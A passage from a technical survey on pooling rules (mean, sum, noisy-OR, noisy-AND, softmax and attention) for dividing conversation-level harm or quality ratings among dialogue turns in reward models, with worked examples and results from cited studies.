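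A scorer that reads the prefix can also fail to distinguish the harmful reply from the turns after it. "You're welcome" after instructions for poisoning a dog occurs only in harmful conversations, so a flexible enough scorer can give every turn after the harmful reply a high badness score. Turns before the harmful reply are less likely to be wrongly given a high score, since similar prefixes occur in harmless conversations.

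For helpfulness ratings, Doran and Ray's proof doesn't apply, because good replies do occur in bad conversations. Mean pooling can still separate a reply's contribution from that of the replies it usually appears with if the combinations vary enough, much as a regression does. This may take a lot of data, because conversations vary in many ways. Xu and Frank needed more than 1,000 bags to estimate the instance model accurately, even though their artificial bags had only two attributes per instance and labels that followed the log-odds average exactly.

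As with other methods tried on the musk data, predicting the labels well would not show whether the assumption behind mean pooling fails. Xu and Frank's ordinary mean misclassified 13.3% of molecules in the first musk dataset and 15.9% in the second, compared with 11.1% and 17.5% for diverse density with a noisy-OR.

### A grave turn in a long conversation

The mean has another problem with harm labels. Suppose one turn in a conversation has a badness of 0.80 and all the others have 0.05. The table compares such conversations with ones in which every turn has 0.05.

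| | 5 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, one turn at 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.069 |
| Mean, all turns at 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sum, one turn at 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Sum, all turns at 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

With mean pooling, the grave turn raises the score by $0.75/n$, which is 0.15 in a five-turn conversation but only 0.019 in a forty-turn one. A cut-off low enough to flag the forty-turn conversation would also flag a five-turn conversation with a mean of 0.08, whose worst reply is only mildly dubious at 0.20. Mean pooling also weakens training, because the grave turn in the forty-turn conversation gets only one-fortieth of the correction.

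With sum pooling, the grave turn adds 0.75 regardless of the conversation's length, so it isn't diluted. But the harmless forty-turn conversation scores 2.00, twice as much as the harmful five-turn one, and no single cut-off on the sum can classify both correctly.

Averaging only the highest scores is a partial remedy. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (Shanmugam, Blalock and Guttag, 2018) used this method to predict cardiovascular death from heart recordings. Each instance was a short series of heartbeats, with up to 1,000 series per patient. Training used the patient's outcome as the label for every series, and the patient's risk score was the mean of the highest 20% of predictions. The method reached an AUROC of 0.81 for death within 90 days, compared with 0.64 for a version that learned how to combine the predictions. Averaging the top 10% or 50%, or taking the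 median, made no significant difference, so there is little reason to prefer one average over another on this dataset.

Averaging a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring turns still dilutes a high score as the conversation gets longer. The top 20% of five turns is one turn, with a score of 0.80, while the top 20% of forty turns is eight turns, with a mean of 0.14. Averaging a fixed number of turns avoids this because the two highest scores average 0.425 at either length.

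### Length as a source of reward

The zero point of the turn scores matters when they are summed. Adding a constant $c$ to every turn score changes a conversation's mean by $c$ but its sum by $nc$, so the sum favours long conversations more if $c$ is positive and short ones more if $c$ is negative. Quality scores lie between 0 and 1, so an extra turn can't lower their sum. B's qualities add up to 3.7, and a sixth reply with a quality of 0.1 would raise the sum to 3.8 but lower the mean from 0.74 to 0.63. If the reward were minus the badness, the assistant would do best by ending the conversation early.

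The same thing happens when a reward model learns turn rewards from ratings. Suppose five equally good replies earn a rating of 0.75, so sum pooling gives each reply 0.15. The model then predicts 3.0 for twenty such replies. If users also rate the longer conversation 0.75, the scorer has to lower the replies' scores, although the replies are no worse.

Developers sometimes want a dialogue's length to affect its reward. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), an assistant asks questions to find out what the user needs, and the reward for the whole dialogue is a score for how well it covered the answer, minus a fixed penalty per turn. *EIBench* rewards individual turns for improving a simulated user's emotional state and relationship with the assistant. If such a reward is exactly the change in a state value, the sum over turns equals the final value minus the starting one, so extra turns increase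 the total only if they improve the state.

Length can also distort credit within a conversation. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, found that the sum of rewards from a given turn onward rose with the turn's position, although the immediate rewards showed no trend. This would happen if rewards were negative on average, since later turns have fewer rewards left to add up. The method corrects for this by comparing each turn only with turns at the same position in other attempts.

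When the conversations being compared have the same length, the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sums weighted turn rewards for a model that infers a user's preferences turn by turn from an existing dialogue. Competing attempts at the same dialogue therefore have the same number of turns, so length gives none of them an advantage.

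The mean removes the direct reward for length but creates an incentive to pad. If the assistant in Conversation A followed its harmful advice with twenty bland replies of badness 0.05, the mean badness would fall from 0.22 to 0.084, even though the harmful advice would be unchanged.

### One rating divided among a conversation's turns

The most direct test of sum pooling on dialogue uses CANDOR, a corpus of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, trained a small text model to score each utterance so that the scores in a conversation add up to the rating $R$:

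$$L=\Bigl(R-\sum_t r_t\Bigr)^2 .$$

Many different sets of turn rewards can give the same sum, so a small loss doesn't show that the credit went to the right turns.

To save computation, the team used a method from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. It scores a random sample of $K$ turns out of $T$ and scales their sum up by $T/K$. Ren and colleagues prove that this adds a penalty to the loss,

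$$T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t)\cdot\frac1K\Bigl(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Bigr),$$

where the variance is taken over the turns of one conversation. With 32 turns sampled out of 160, the penalty is 644 times the variance, so the method favours turn rewards that are nearly equal. At $K=1$, each step gets the average return of the trajectories that contain it, divided by their length, which is label inheritance for ratings.

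This flattening helped in Ren and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots, where the version with the penalty beat the one without it in most environments. But the return in those tasks really was a sum of step rewards. On CANDOR, the sum-trained model had a squared error of 172 on the ratings, compared with 245 for always predicting the average rating, so it learned something about whole conversations. But its turn rewards were nearly flat, with a variance of 0.023, and hardly depended on whether the listener looked happy.

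Lee and colleagues then added a second training signal, which rewarded utterances that made the listener look happy. They used each reward model to train Llama 2, an open language model, and asked crowdworkers to judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each criterion.

| Reward used in training | Likely to make the user feel good | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
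|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| Sum only | 16.3% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
| Facial reactions only | 25.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| Both | 44.3% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

Training on the sum alone made Llama 2 worse on all eight measures. One of its replies begins "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it, um", which may reflect the bias toward ordinary turns. CANDOR's speakers say "um" and "like" constantly and mostly rate their conversations highly, so filler words could easily get credit for those ratings. But the study trained each reward model only once, and reinforcement learning can also degrade a model's language for other reasons. The experiment didn't include mean or max pooling, so it can't show whether another rule would have done better.

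The follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, keeps the sum but uses a language model, o3-mini, to divide the rating. The model is prompted to give scores that add up to the final rating, and one version of the prompt also describes the listener's expressions, gaze and voice. The small reward model was trained on these scores using 360 conversations and tested on 40.

The squared error on the ratings fell to about 25, which is unsurprising because o3-mini was given each rating and told to divide it among the turns, so the scores should nearly add up to it. In the transcript-only version, the turn rewards had no positive relationship with the listener's facial expression (a difference of −0.001 between happy and other reactions, compared with 0.063 for the 2024 method that used both signals). Evidently, turn rewards can add up to nearly the correct rating without reflecting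 the listener's reactions to individual turns.

Replies from the model trained with transcript-only rewards nevertheless made crowdworkers want to talk to it again 20.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% for untrained Llama 2 and 2.3% for the model trained on the sum alone. The 2024 method with facial reactions did slightly better, at 23.3%. A language model's judgement about which turns mattered seems to add information that the rating and the sum don't contain.

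### Therapy segments with inherited ratings

Li, Baucom and Georgiou (2016), in *Sparsely Connected and Disjointly Trained Deep Neural Networks*, applied label inheritance to the recordings of couples in therapy. They cut each spouse's speech into overlapping 20-second segments and gave every segment the session's rating, high or low. They selected sessions as Gibson and colleagues did and tested on couples who were not in the training data. The best network classified 75.4% of sessions correctly for acceptance, 77.1% for negativity and 75.7% for blame, compared with 68.6%, 73.2% and 73.2% for a simpler baseline.

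The method scores a session by the geometric mean of its segment scores $q_i$, $\exp\bigl(\frac1L\sum_i\ln q_i\bigr)$, where $L$ is the number of segments. One very low segment score can lower this mean far more than one very high score can raise it, which would be bad for harm labels. If nine segments score 0.9 for blame and one scores 0.01, the session gets 0.57. If nine score 0.1 and one scores 0.99, it gets 0.13.

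Li and colleagues also wanted to track behaviour within a session. In the session they plot, blame and negativity rise and fall together while acceptance moves the opposite way, which they consider intuitive. But inherited labels alone could produce this pattern, because sessions rated high for blame tend to be rated high for negativity too. Without ratings of single segments, the study can't show that the peaks match when the behaviour occurred.

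### Averages of turn rewards that already exist

Taking the mean is much less risky when a judge has already scored each turn. *CM2* (2026), which trains assistants to use software tools, checks each turn against a list of criteria and averages the results over the dialogue. The dialogue reward stays between 0 and 1 regardless of the dialogue's length, and a separate comparison of individual turns preserves the differences between them.

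*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* also represents each dialogue by the mean of its turn rewards. It trains a model to play customers who receive sales calls about financial products. Half of each turn's reward is the same for every turn in the dialogue and measures how well the customer's replies as a whole match an assigned personality. The other half scores the turn itself for coherence, naturalness, relevance to the business topic and lack of repetition.

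A repetitive reply receives a penalty of 0.075 on its own turn. In a seven-turn dialogue, this lowers the mean by only 0.011, but training still applies the full penalty to the repetitive turn because it credits each turn separately.

After this training, judged naturalness rose from 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5, and the match with the assigned personality rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Both measures were also part of the training reward, so some improvement was expected. The study didn't compare the mean with a sum or a minimum. Its turn rewards came from a judge and similarity measures, so the gains don't show that averaging can recover turn rewards from conversation labels.

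## Noisy-OR pooling

Noisy-OR pooling makes the standard multiple-instance assumption and also assumes that turns are good or bad independently of one another. If two replies each have an independent 50% chance of being harmful, it correctly gives the dialogue a 75% chance of containing a harmful reply, while max pooling gives 50%.

Under the standard assumption, a conversation is harmless only if every turn is harmless. Turn $t$ is harmless with probability $1-b_t$, and for independent turns these probabilities multiply:

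$$1-\hat y=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-b_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat y=1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-b_t).$$

Conversation A is harmless with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.146, so its pooled badness is 0.854.

The name "noisy-OR" comes from probabilistic networks, which model how causes produce effects. Flu and malaria, for example, can each cause a fever. An ordinary OR would predict a fever in every patient who has either disease, whereas a noisy OR gives each disease its own probability of causing a fever, independently of the other. Viola, Platt and Zhang, in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection* (2005), cite Heckerman's 1989 algorithm for diagnosing several diseases at once as their source for the model.

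Maron and Lozano-Perez, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning* (1998), used noisy-OR in diverse density, the method that Gibson and colleagues later applied to couples' sessions. The closer an instance lies to a candidate point in the feature space, the more likely it is to match, and the noisy-OR gives "the probability that not all points missed the target". In an artificial test with fifty points per bag, the highest peak in diverse density fell inside the small target square, while an ordinary density count had no clear peak. Fifty points is a large bag for noisy-OR, but the matching probability falls so steeply with distance that most of the points probably contributed almost nothing.

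Viola and colleagues trained a detector to find people in video conferences. They turned the box drawn around each head into a positive bag of overlapping image windows. At a 10% false-positive rate, noisy-OR improved the detection rate by nearly 15% over ordinary boosting. Overlapping windows are far from independent, so noisy-OR can still work when its independence assumption is violated. This result may not carry over to dialogue, because every window in a positive bag was close to a person, whereas most turns in a harmful conversation may have nothing to do with the harm.

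### How noisy-OR divides the correction

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln(1-\hat y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln(1-b_t).$$

For a harmless conversation, the cross-entropy loss is minus this sum, which is the same loss the scorer would have if a reviewer had marked each turn harmless separately. A harmless forty-turn conversation therefore provides a training signal for all forty turns, whereas max pooling would provide one only for the highest-scoring turn.

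A harmful label doesn't split up in this way. The slope of the pooled value for one turn is the probability that all the other turns are harmless:

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial b_t}=\prod_{j\ne t}(1-b_j)=\frac{1-\hat y}{1-b_t}.$$

In Conversation A, the slope is 0.73 for the third reply and between 0.15 and 0.16 for the other four. Multiplying each slope by the shared factor of −1.17 gives a gradient of −0.86 for the third reply and −0.18 or −0.19 for the others.

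If the scorer computes badness with a logistic function, the gradient for its raw output $z_t$ is even simpler, as Viola and colleagues showed:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=-\frac{1-\hat y}{\hat y}\,b_t\ \text{ (harmful)},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=b_t\ \text{ (harmless)}.$$

Under noisy-OR, each turn's share of the correction from a harmful label is proportional to its current score. The third reply in A gets 73% of the correction and the four harmless replies share 27%, whereas under mean pooling those four share 63%. Noisy-OR also spreads the correction more evenly than max pooling when the scores don't yet show which turn is the witness. If a role-play opening scores 0.52 and the harmful reply after it scores 0.50, noisy-OR corrects the two almost equally, while max pooling would correct only the opening.

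Once one turn accounts for the label, though, the other turns receive very little gradient. Suppose A's fifth reply is also harmful but has a score of 0.05. Its gradient is −0.18 when the third reply's score is 0.80, but only −0.008 when that score reaches 0.99. Milder harms that accompany severe ones are therefore still hard to learn, much as they are under max pooling.

When each harmful conversation contains one recognisable harmful turn, noisy-OR avoids the bias that mean pooling showed. Once that turn scores 1, the conversation has no loss, whatever its ordinary turns score. A harmless conversation of $n$ turns has a loss of $-n\ln(1-u)$, where $u$ is the score of ordinary turns, which is lowest at $u=0$. The correct turn scores therefore minimise the total loss at any conversation length. Difficulties arise when the scorer can't recognise the harmful turn or hasn't yet learned to.

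### Forty faintly suspect turns

Suppose every turn in a forty-turn conversation has a badness of 0.05. The pooled score is $1-0.95^{40}=0.87$. If a reviewer marked the conversation harmful, the loss is only 0.14, so the model fits the label fairly well without identifying any harmful turn.

The arithmetic is correct if each turn has an independent 5% chance of being harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) makes the related point that under a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At 5% per turn, a conversation is more likely than not to contain a harmful turn once it reaches fourteen turns. But a score of 0.05 often reflects only slight uncertainty about whether the turn is harmful, and forty such scores don't represent forty independent risks.

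The length bias also gives training an easy way out. If a proportion $p$ of $n$-turn conversations is harmful and the scorer gives every turn the same score $u$, the loss is lowest when the pooled score equals $p$:

$$u=1-(1-p)^{1/n}.$$

If half the conversations are harmful, $u$ is 0.129 for five-turn conversations and 0.017 for forty-turn ones. Because corrections are proportional to the current score, a harmful turn in a forty-turn conversation initially gets about an eighth of the correction it would get in a five-turn one. The scorer can still move away from this starting point, because harmful turns occur only in harmful conversations, but it does so slowly at first.

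### Several turns with one fault

The independence assumption fails most plainly when neighbouring turns share a fault. For example, an assistant might recommend an unusual dose of a drug and repeat it in the next four replies. If the scorer gives the dose a 60% chance of being dangerous, each of the five replies gets 0.6. Either all five are harmful or none is, so the conversation's chance of being harmful is also 60%, but noisy-OR gives 99%. If the reviewer then marks the conversation harmless, the loss is five times what it would be for a single mention.

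In general, the true probability of at least one bad turn equals the maximum when the turns' faults coincide completely, and the noisy-OR when they are independent. If turns tend to be bad together, it lies in between. (This follows from elementary probability and says nothing about how often dialogue is closer to one end.)

The overlap is worse when the scorer reads the prefix, because a flawed reply stays in the prefix of every later turn. Jia and colleagues emphasise that the prefixes of a worked solution are highly dependent and redundant, which violates the independence that multiple-instance methods commonly assume.

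One can keep the formula and drop independence by changing what the turn score means. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define $h_t$ as the probability that step $t$ contains the first error, given that all earlier steps were correct. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of at least one error is then exactly

$$1-\prod_t(1-h_t),$$

however strongly the steps depend on one another. In the drug example, $h$ is 0.6 for the first mention of the dose and 0 for the repetitions, because if the first mention was safe, so are they. The pooled value is 0.6, as it should be.

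Zhang and colleagues use $\ln(1-h_t)$ as the reward for each step. When choosing among 128 solutions to each problem in a mathematics benchmark, their model picked a correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a model trained to classify steps separately. With eight solutions, it did slightly worse than the other model, at 53.0% against 54.2%. Their training data also marked where the first error occurred, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn these conditional scores from whole-solution labels alone. Under this definition, an error is permanent. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by adding a probability of repair at each step. When that probability is zero, the formula reduces to the product.

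### The test on speech and audio

*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) uses short frames of audio as instances, so its results apply to dialogue only by analogy. Wang, Li and Metze expected noisy-OR to have some advantages because it has a probabilistic interpretation and sends an error signal to every instance.

In the first experiment, they trained recurrent networks on 206 hours of recorded talks. The labels stated which of 39 phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) occurred in each utterance, but not when or in what order. The networks then had to transcribe new utterances. In the second, they trained networks on about 50,000 ten-second recordings labelled for 17 vehicle and warning sounds. The networks had to name the sounds in each recording and find when they occurred.

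| Measure | Max | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| Phone error rate, speech (lower is better) | 40.7% | 91.5% |
| F1 for naming sounds in a recording | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| F1 for locating sounds, best possible cut-offs | 45.8 | 40.9 |
| Error rate for locating sounds, best possible cut-offs | 75.7% | 83.5% |

For comparison, a network that also learned from the order of the phonemes had a phone error rate of 14.9%. The noisy-OR network left most of its transcripts blank, but in the audio task it identified the sounds in a recording about as well as the max-pooling network. A developer who checked only bag labels would therefore have missed this failure.

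Wang and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the product. The first is that noisy-OR penalizes false alarms heavily. The max-pooling network wrongly detected the sound "th" in one utterance, with scores above 0.999 in seven consecutive frames. Under max pooling, this mistake added about 15.5 to the loss. Noisy-OR would have penalized each frame separately, adding at least 48 in total, although the seven frames were a single mistake. The noisy-OR network therefore learned to keep its peaks small.

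Noisy-OR also penalizes missed detections only weakly. The short "i" sound had a score of around 0.02 throughout a 130-frame utterance, which pools to 0.93. The network therefore predicted the label correctly without detecting the sound in any frame, and the error signal did little to raise any score. Another vowel scored around 0.2, which pools to within $10^{-12}$ of 1 and leaves practically no error signal. Wang and colleagues conclude that this problem is inherent in noisy-OR and "limits its use to small bags".

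The speech figures probably understate how much the noisy-OR network had learned. Any frame in which no phoneme reached 0.5 counted as blank, so scores that rose in the right places but stayed below 0.5 would still produce an empty transcript. In the audio experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried the best possible cut-offs for both networks, and with these noisy-OR trailed by only 5 points of F1. Its scores were much too small, and their ordering was somewhat worse than the other network's. Reinforcement learning that rescales rewards within a group of attempts could tolerate scores that are too small better than scores that are poorly ordered.

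Conversations are also an easier case than audio because few have 130 turns, and adjacent turns differ far more than adjacent frames. No study appears to have repeated the audio comparison on dialogue turns, and Jia and colleagues did not include noisy-OR in their comparison on mathematical solutions.

### Leaks, length and noisy-AND

Some harmful labels have no harmful turn for the scorer to find. The reviewer may have made a mistake, or the harm may lie in an image the model never received. Noisy-OR has to blame some turn anyway. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules*, faced this problem with lung scans, where a detector sometimes misses the malignant nodule and leaves only benign ones to explain a cancer. They added an imaginary nodule with a learned probability $b_0$, called a leak:

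$$\hat y=1-(1-b_0)\prod_t(1-b_t).$$

On the test scans, the cross-entropy loss was 0.4060 with the leak, 0.4090 for max pooling and 0.4185 for plain noisy-OR. The differences are small, and the loss measures only how well the model predicted cancer for the whole patient. In dialogue, a leak could account for the base rate of harm, so that ordinary turns don't need small scores that add up to it. If the leak grows too large, however, it also accounts for harm that should be attributed to real witnesses.

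The leak doesn't remove the length bias, because the product still has a factor for every turn. Liao and colleagues avoided that problem by pooling only the five most suspicious nodules. Doing the same with turns would reduce the forty-turn example from 0.87 to 0.23, but would correct only five turns in each conversation.

A developer could also let the leak, or the scorer's starting value, depend on the number of turns. The formula for $u$ above gives a starting value that keeps long conversations from beginning training with a pooled score near 1. Burden and colleagues found that length and a measure of complexity alone predicted harm in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations better than base rates did. A leak that varies with length could absorb this pattern and keep it out of the turn scores. But as the CoSafe data showed, length may predict harm only because of how the dataset was assembled,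 and the leak would fit that pattern too.

Kraus, Ba and Frey (2015), in *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning*, gave up on noisy-OR altogether. Their images often contained hundreds of cells, and they found the rule too sensitive to outliers to work. They replaced it with *noisy-AND*, which makes a bag positive when the mean instance score $\bar b$ passes a learned threshold $\beta$:

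$$\hat y=\frac{\sigma\bigl(a(\bar b-\beta)\bigr)-\sigma(-a\beta)}{\sigma\bigl(a(1-\beta)\bigr)-\sigma(-a\beta)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a$ sets how sharp the threshold is. The fraction stretches the curve so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Despite the name, noisy-AND is a version of mean pooling. It uses only the average turn score, so every turn score gets the same gradient, and harmless turns dilute a harmful one. With $a=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, Conversation A scores 0.68, but adding twenty replies with a badness of 0.05 each lowers its score to 0.26. The rule suits labels that depend on the proportion of bad turns, such as whether an assistant was condescending for much of a session.

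On images of yeast cells, noisy-AND with $a=10$ had an average precision of 0.950 for whole images (the bags), compared with 0.915 for plain averaging. For hand-labelled single cells (the instances), noisy-AND had 0.738 and averaging had 0.741, so noisy-AND improved the bag predictions but not the instance scores.

Grahn (2021), in *mil-benchmarks*, nevertheless found that noisy-AND worked well under the standard assumption. In bags of three to seven small photographs, noisy-AND had an F1 of 0.766 for bag labels, compared with 0.546 for max pooling. One positive photograph in seven moves the mean by about 0.14, enough for a learned threshold to detect, whereas one turn in forty moves it by 0.025. The max-pooling network also appears to have taken separate maxima for its "positive" and "negative" outputs, which differs slightly from the standard rule and may have lowered its score. Grahn didn't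 test noisy-OR or score single photographs.

*Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) points out that multiplying many small numbers can produce one too small for a computer to represent. Adding their logarithms, $\ln(1-b_t)$, avoids this.

### Products of step scores

With quality scores, noisy-OR becomes the product $\prod_t q_t$, which researchers use to rank worked solutions to mathematics problems. They sample many solutions, multiply the step scores in each and keep the one with the highest product. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the product with the minimum and found only minor differences in accuracy. It adopted the product and noted a slight bias against solutions with more steps, since each step that scores below 1 lowers the product. At a quality of 0.95 per step, five steps give 0.77 and forty give 0.13.

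*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much this sensitivity affects which solution is selected. Each test replaced one of 32 candidates with a copy of a solution with one step removed, then checked whether the selection changed. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which tends to raise the product. The selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two benchmarks, by an average of 9.6 percentage points.

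Accuracy hardly differed between the product and the geometric mean in the one case where Zheng reports it in detail. With a scorer from the Qwen family and unedited solutions, both rules selected 447 correct answers out of 500 on the easier benchmark. On the harder one, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. Many different solutions reach the same correct answer, so an unstable choice of solution often leaves accuracy unchanged. Dialogues have no such final answer, so the instability would not be masked in this way.

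Multiplication is also unsuitable when each score already estimates the chance of final success. Some reward models estimate a step's value by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the correct answer. If that proportion is 50% after each of five steps, the solution still has a 50% chance of success, but the product is 3%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore advises against multiplying such estimates and found that the last step's score worked much better. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) had also found the last score best for a model of this kind. A turn score that predicts the user's final rating from the conversation so far has the same problem, because it already takes the earlier turns into account.

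### When conversations are short enough

For noisy-OR, a conversation is short when the badness scores of its ordinary turns add up to much less than 1. Five turns at 0.01 pool to 0.05, so they explain almost none of a harmful label, and the scorer has to give a witness turn a high score to fit it. Five turns at 0.05 pool to 0.23, which is still tolerable, but forty turns need scores of about 0.006 to stay at that level. Noisy-OR is therefore reasonable for harm labels on exchanges of a few turns, particularly when a conversation may contain several separate harms and each reply is scored on whether it adds a new one. A developer can check the scores without turn labels by looking at the highest turn score in each conversation the model flags. If many flagged conversations have no turn above 0.2, the model is predicting labels by adding up small scores, and those scores are a poor basis for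 rewarding single turns.

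## Softmax-weighted and learned-attention pooling

Max pooling corrects a single turn, mean pooling corrects every turn equally, and noisy-OR breaks down in long conversations. A common compromise is a weighted average, in which some turns count for more than others:

$$\hat y=\sum_{t=1}^{n}w_t s_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}w_t=1 .$$

Softmax weighting uses a fixed formula to compute each turn's weight from its badness score, so the turn with the highest score always counts most. Attention pooling uses a second learned function to compute the weight from the turn's content, so the weight doesn't have to increase with the score.

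### Weights that follow from the score

*Linear softmax* makes each weight proportional to the score itself, which gives

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_t b_t^2}{\sum_t b_t}.$$

*Temperature softmax* uses an exponential instead, with a temperature $\alpha>0$ that the developer chooses:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{b_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\alpha}} .$$

A temperature close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the worst turn, as max pooling does. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, as in mean pooling. For Conversation A, with its one harmful reply, the rules line up as follows:

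| Rule | Weight of the third reply | Pooled badness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Linear softmax | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A weighted average can't exceed the highest score, so forty turns with a badness of 0.05 each pool to 0.05, whereas noisy-OR gives 0.87. For the same reason, softmax weighting can't represent harm that builds up over many mild turns.

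Harmless turns still dilute a harmful one, and how much depends on the pooling rule. If one turn in forty has a badness of 0.80 and the rest have 0.05, softmax weighting gives a pooled score of 0.09 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.2. Linear softmax gives 0.27, and mean pooling gives 0.07.

How far softmax pooling overscores ordinary turns also depends on the temperature. With one harmful turn in half the conversations, mean pooling gave ordinary turns a score of 0.375 in five-turn conversations and 0.487 in forty-turn ones. Minimising the same expected loss with softmax pooling at temperature 1 gives the correct score of 0 in five-turn conversations but 0.47 in forty-turn ones. At temperature 0.2 it gives 0 in both, so longer conversations need lower temperatures. These results are derived, not experimental.

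Softmax weighting also has an unusual gradient, because changing a score changes its weight as well. For linear softmax,

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial b_t}=\frac{2b_t-\hat y}{\sum_j b_j},$$

which is negative for any turn that scores below half the pooled value. In Conversation A, that boundary is 0.30. A harmful label gives the third reply a gradient of −1.50 and the other four between 0.61 and 0.76, so training raises the third score and lowers the rest. This is ideal if the third reply is the only witness. If the fifth reply is also harmful but scores 0.05, linear softmax pushes its score further down, whereas max pooling would at least leave it alone.

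With a harmless label, the signs reverse, and training moves every score toward half the pooled value. Scores below that level rise at first, but the pooled value keeps falling, so all the scores eventually approach zero.

### Weights from a second function

The standard form of attention pooling comes from *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. The network first computes an embedding $h_t$ for each turn, and a small additional network turns that embedding into a weight:

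$$a_t=\frac{\exp\bigl(w^\top\tanh(Vh_t)\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl(w^\top\tanh(Vh_j)\bigr)},\qquad z=\sum_t a_t h_t .$$

Here $V$ is a matrix and $w$ a vector, both learned from the bag labels along with the rest of the network. A final layer predicts the label from the combined vector $z$. Because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and might miss complicated relationships, a *gated* version multiplies the tanh output by a second learned factor between 0 and 1.

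This form pools embeddings, so it produces no turn scores. The 2018 paper suggests using the weights as a proxy for them. Two variants produce actual scores:

- *Conjunctive pooling* scores each turn separately and takes the weighted average $\hat y=\sum_t a_t s_t$.
- *Additive pooling* multiplies each embedding by its weight, scores the result and adds up the scores. Baručić and Kybic (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning: Attention to Instance Classification*, write it as $\hat y=\sigma\bigl(\sum_t g(a_t h_t)\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g$ is the scorer. Each turn's contribution can be positive or negative, and the contributions add up exactly to the log-odds of the label.

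Conjunctive pooling makes the weighted collective assumption, with weights learned in training. Because that assumption can approximate either the maximum or the mean, attention seems to let the developer avoid choosing between them. However, the model must learn two functions from the conversation labels instead of one.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Under conjunctive pooling, a label constrains only the weighted average. A reply with weight 0.9 and badness 0.8 contributes 0.72 to the prediction, as does a reply with weight 0.72 and badness 1. Because the same two functions compute weight and badness in every conversation, a varied dataset rules out many such substitutions, but not necessarily all.

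Harmless conversations cause a more specific problem. If $v_t$ is a turn's weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, then

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial v_t}=\frac{s_t-\hat y}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

When the label is harmless, training can lower the prediction by taking weight away from turns that score above the average. Suppose a reviewer had marked Conversation A harmless, so that the third reply's badness of 0.80 was a false alarm. If training cuts that reply's weight to 0.02 and splits the rest equally, the prediction drops to 0.09. The prediction now fits the label well, but the third reply still scores 0.80. Its gradient is only 0.02, compared with 5 under max pooling, so further training does little to correct the score. An assistant trained on these scores would be penalized for a harmless reply.

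Temperature softmax closes off this route because a turn's weight can't fall relative to the others unless its score does.

Using the weights themselves as rewards is worse. They add up to 1 in every conversation, so some turn in a harmless $n$-turn chat about passwords must have a weight of at least $1/n$, and it may have 0.9. A large weight shows that a turn affected the prediction, but not in which direction. If the assistant refuses to help with a burglary, the refusal may get the largest weight because it shows the conversation is safe.

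Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, tested whether attention weights show which instances support a label, using bags of handwritten digits. In one task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 counted for the positive label and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it, and the label depended on which side had more distinct digits. An attention model predicted the labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of supporting from opposing digits, its attention weights scored 0.45, compared with 0.42 for random numbers.

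Two other methods applied to the same model did much better. Giving the model each digit as a single-instance bag scored 0.89. Working backwards through the network to divide the prediction among the instances, with positive and negative shares, scored 0.91. In a harder task, where a digit mattered only if a neighbouring number was also in the bag, the two methods scored 0.73 and 0.77, and attention scored 0.61. The single-instance method does worse on this task because it gives a digit the same score in every bag.

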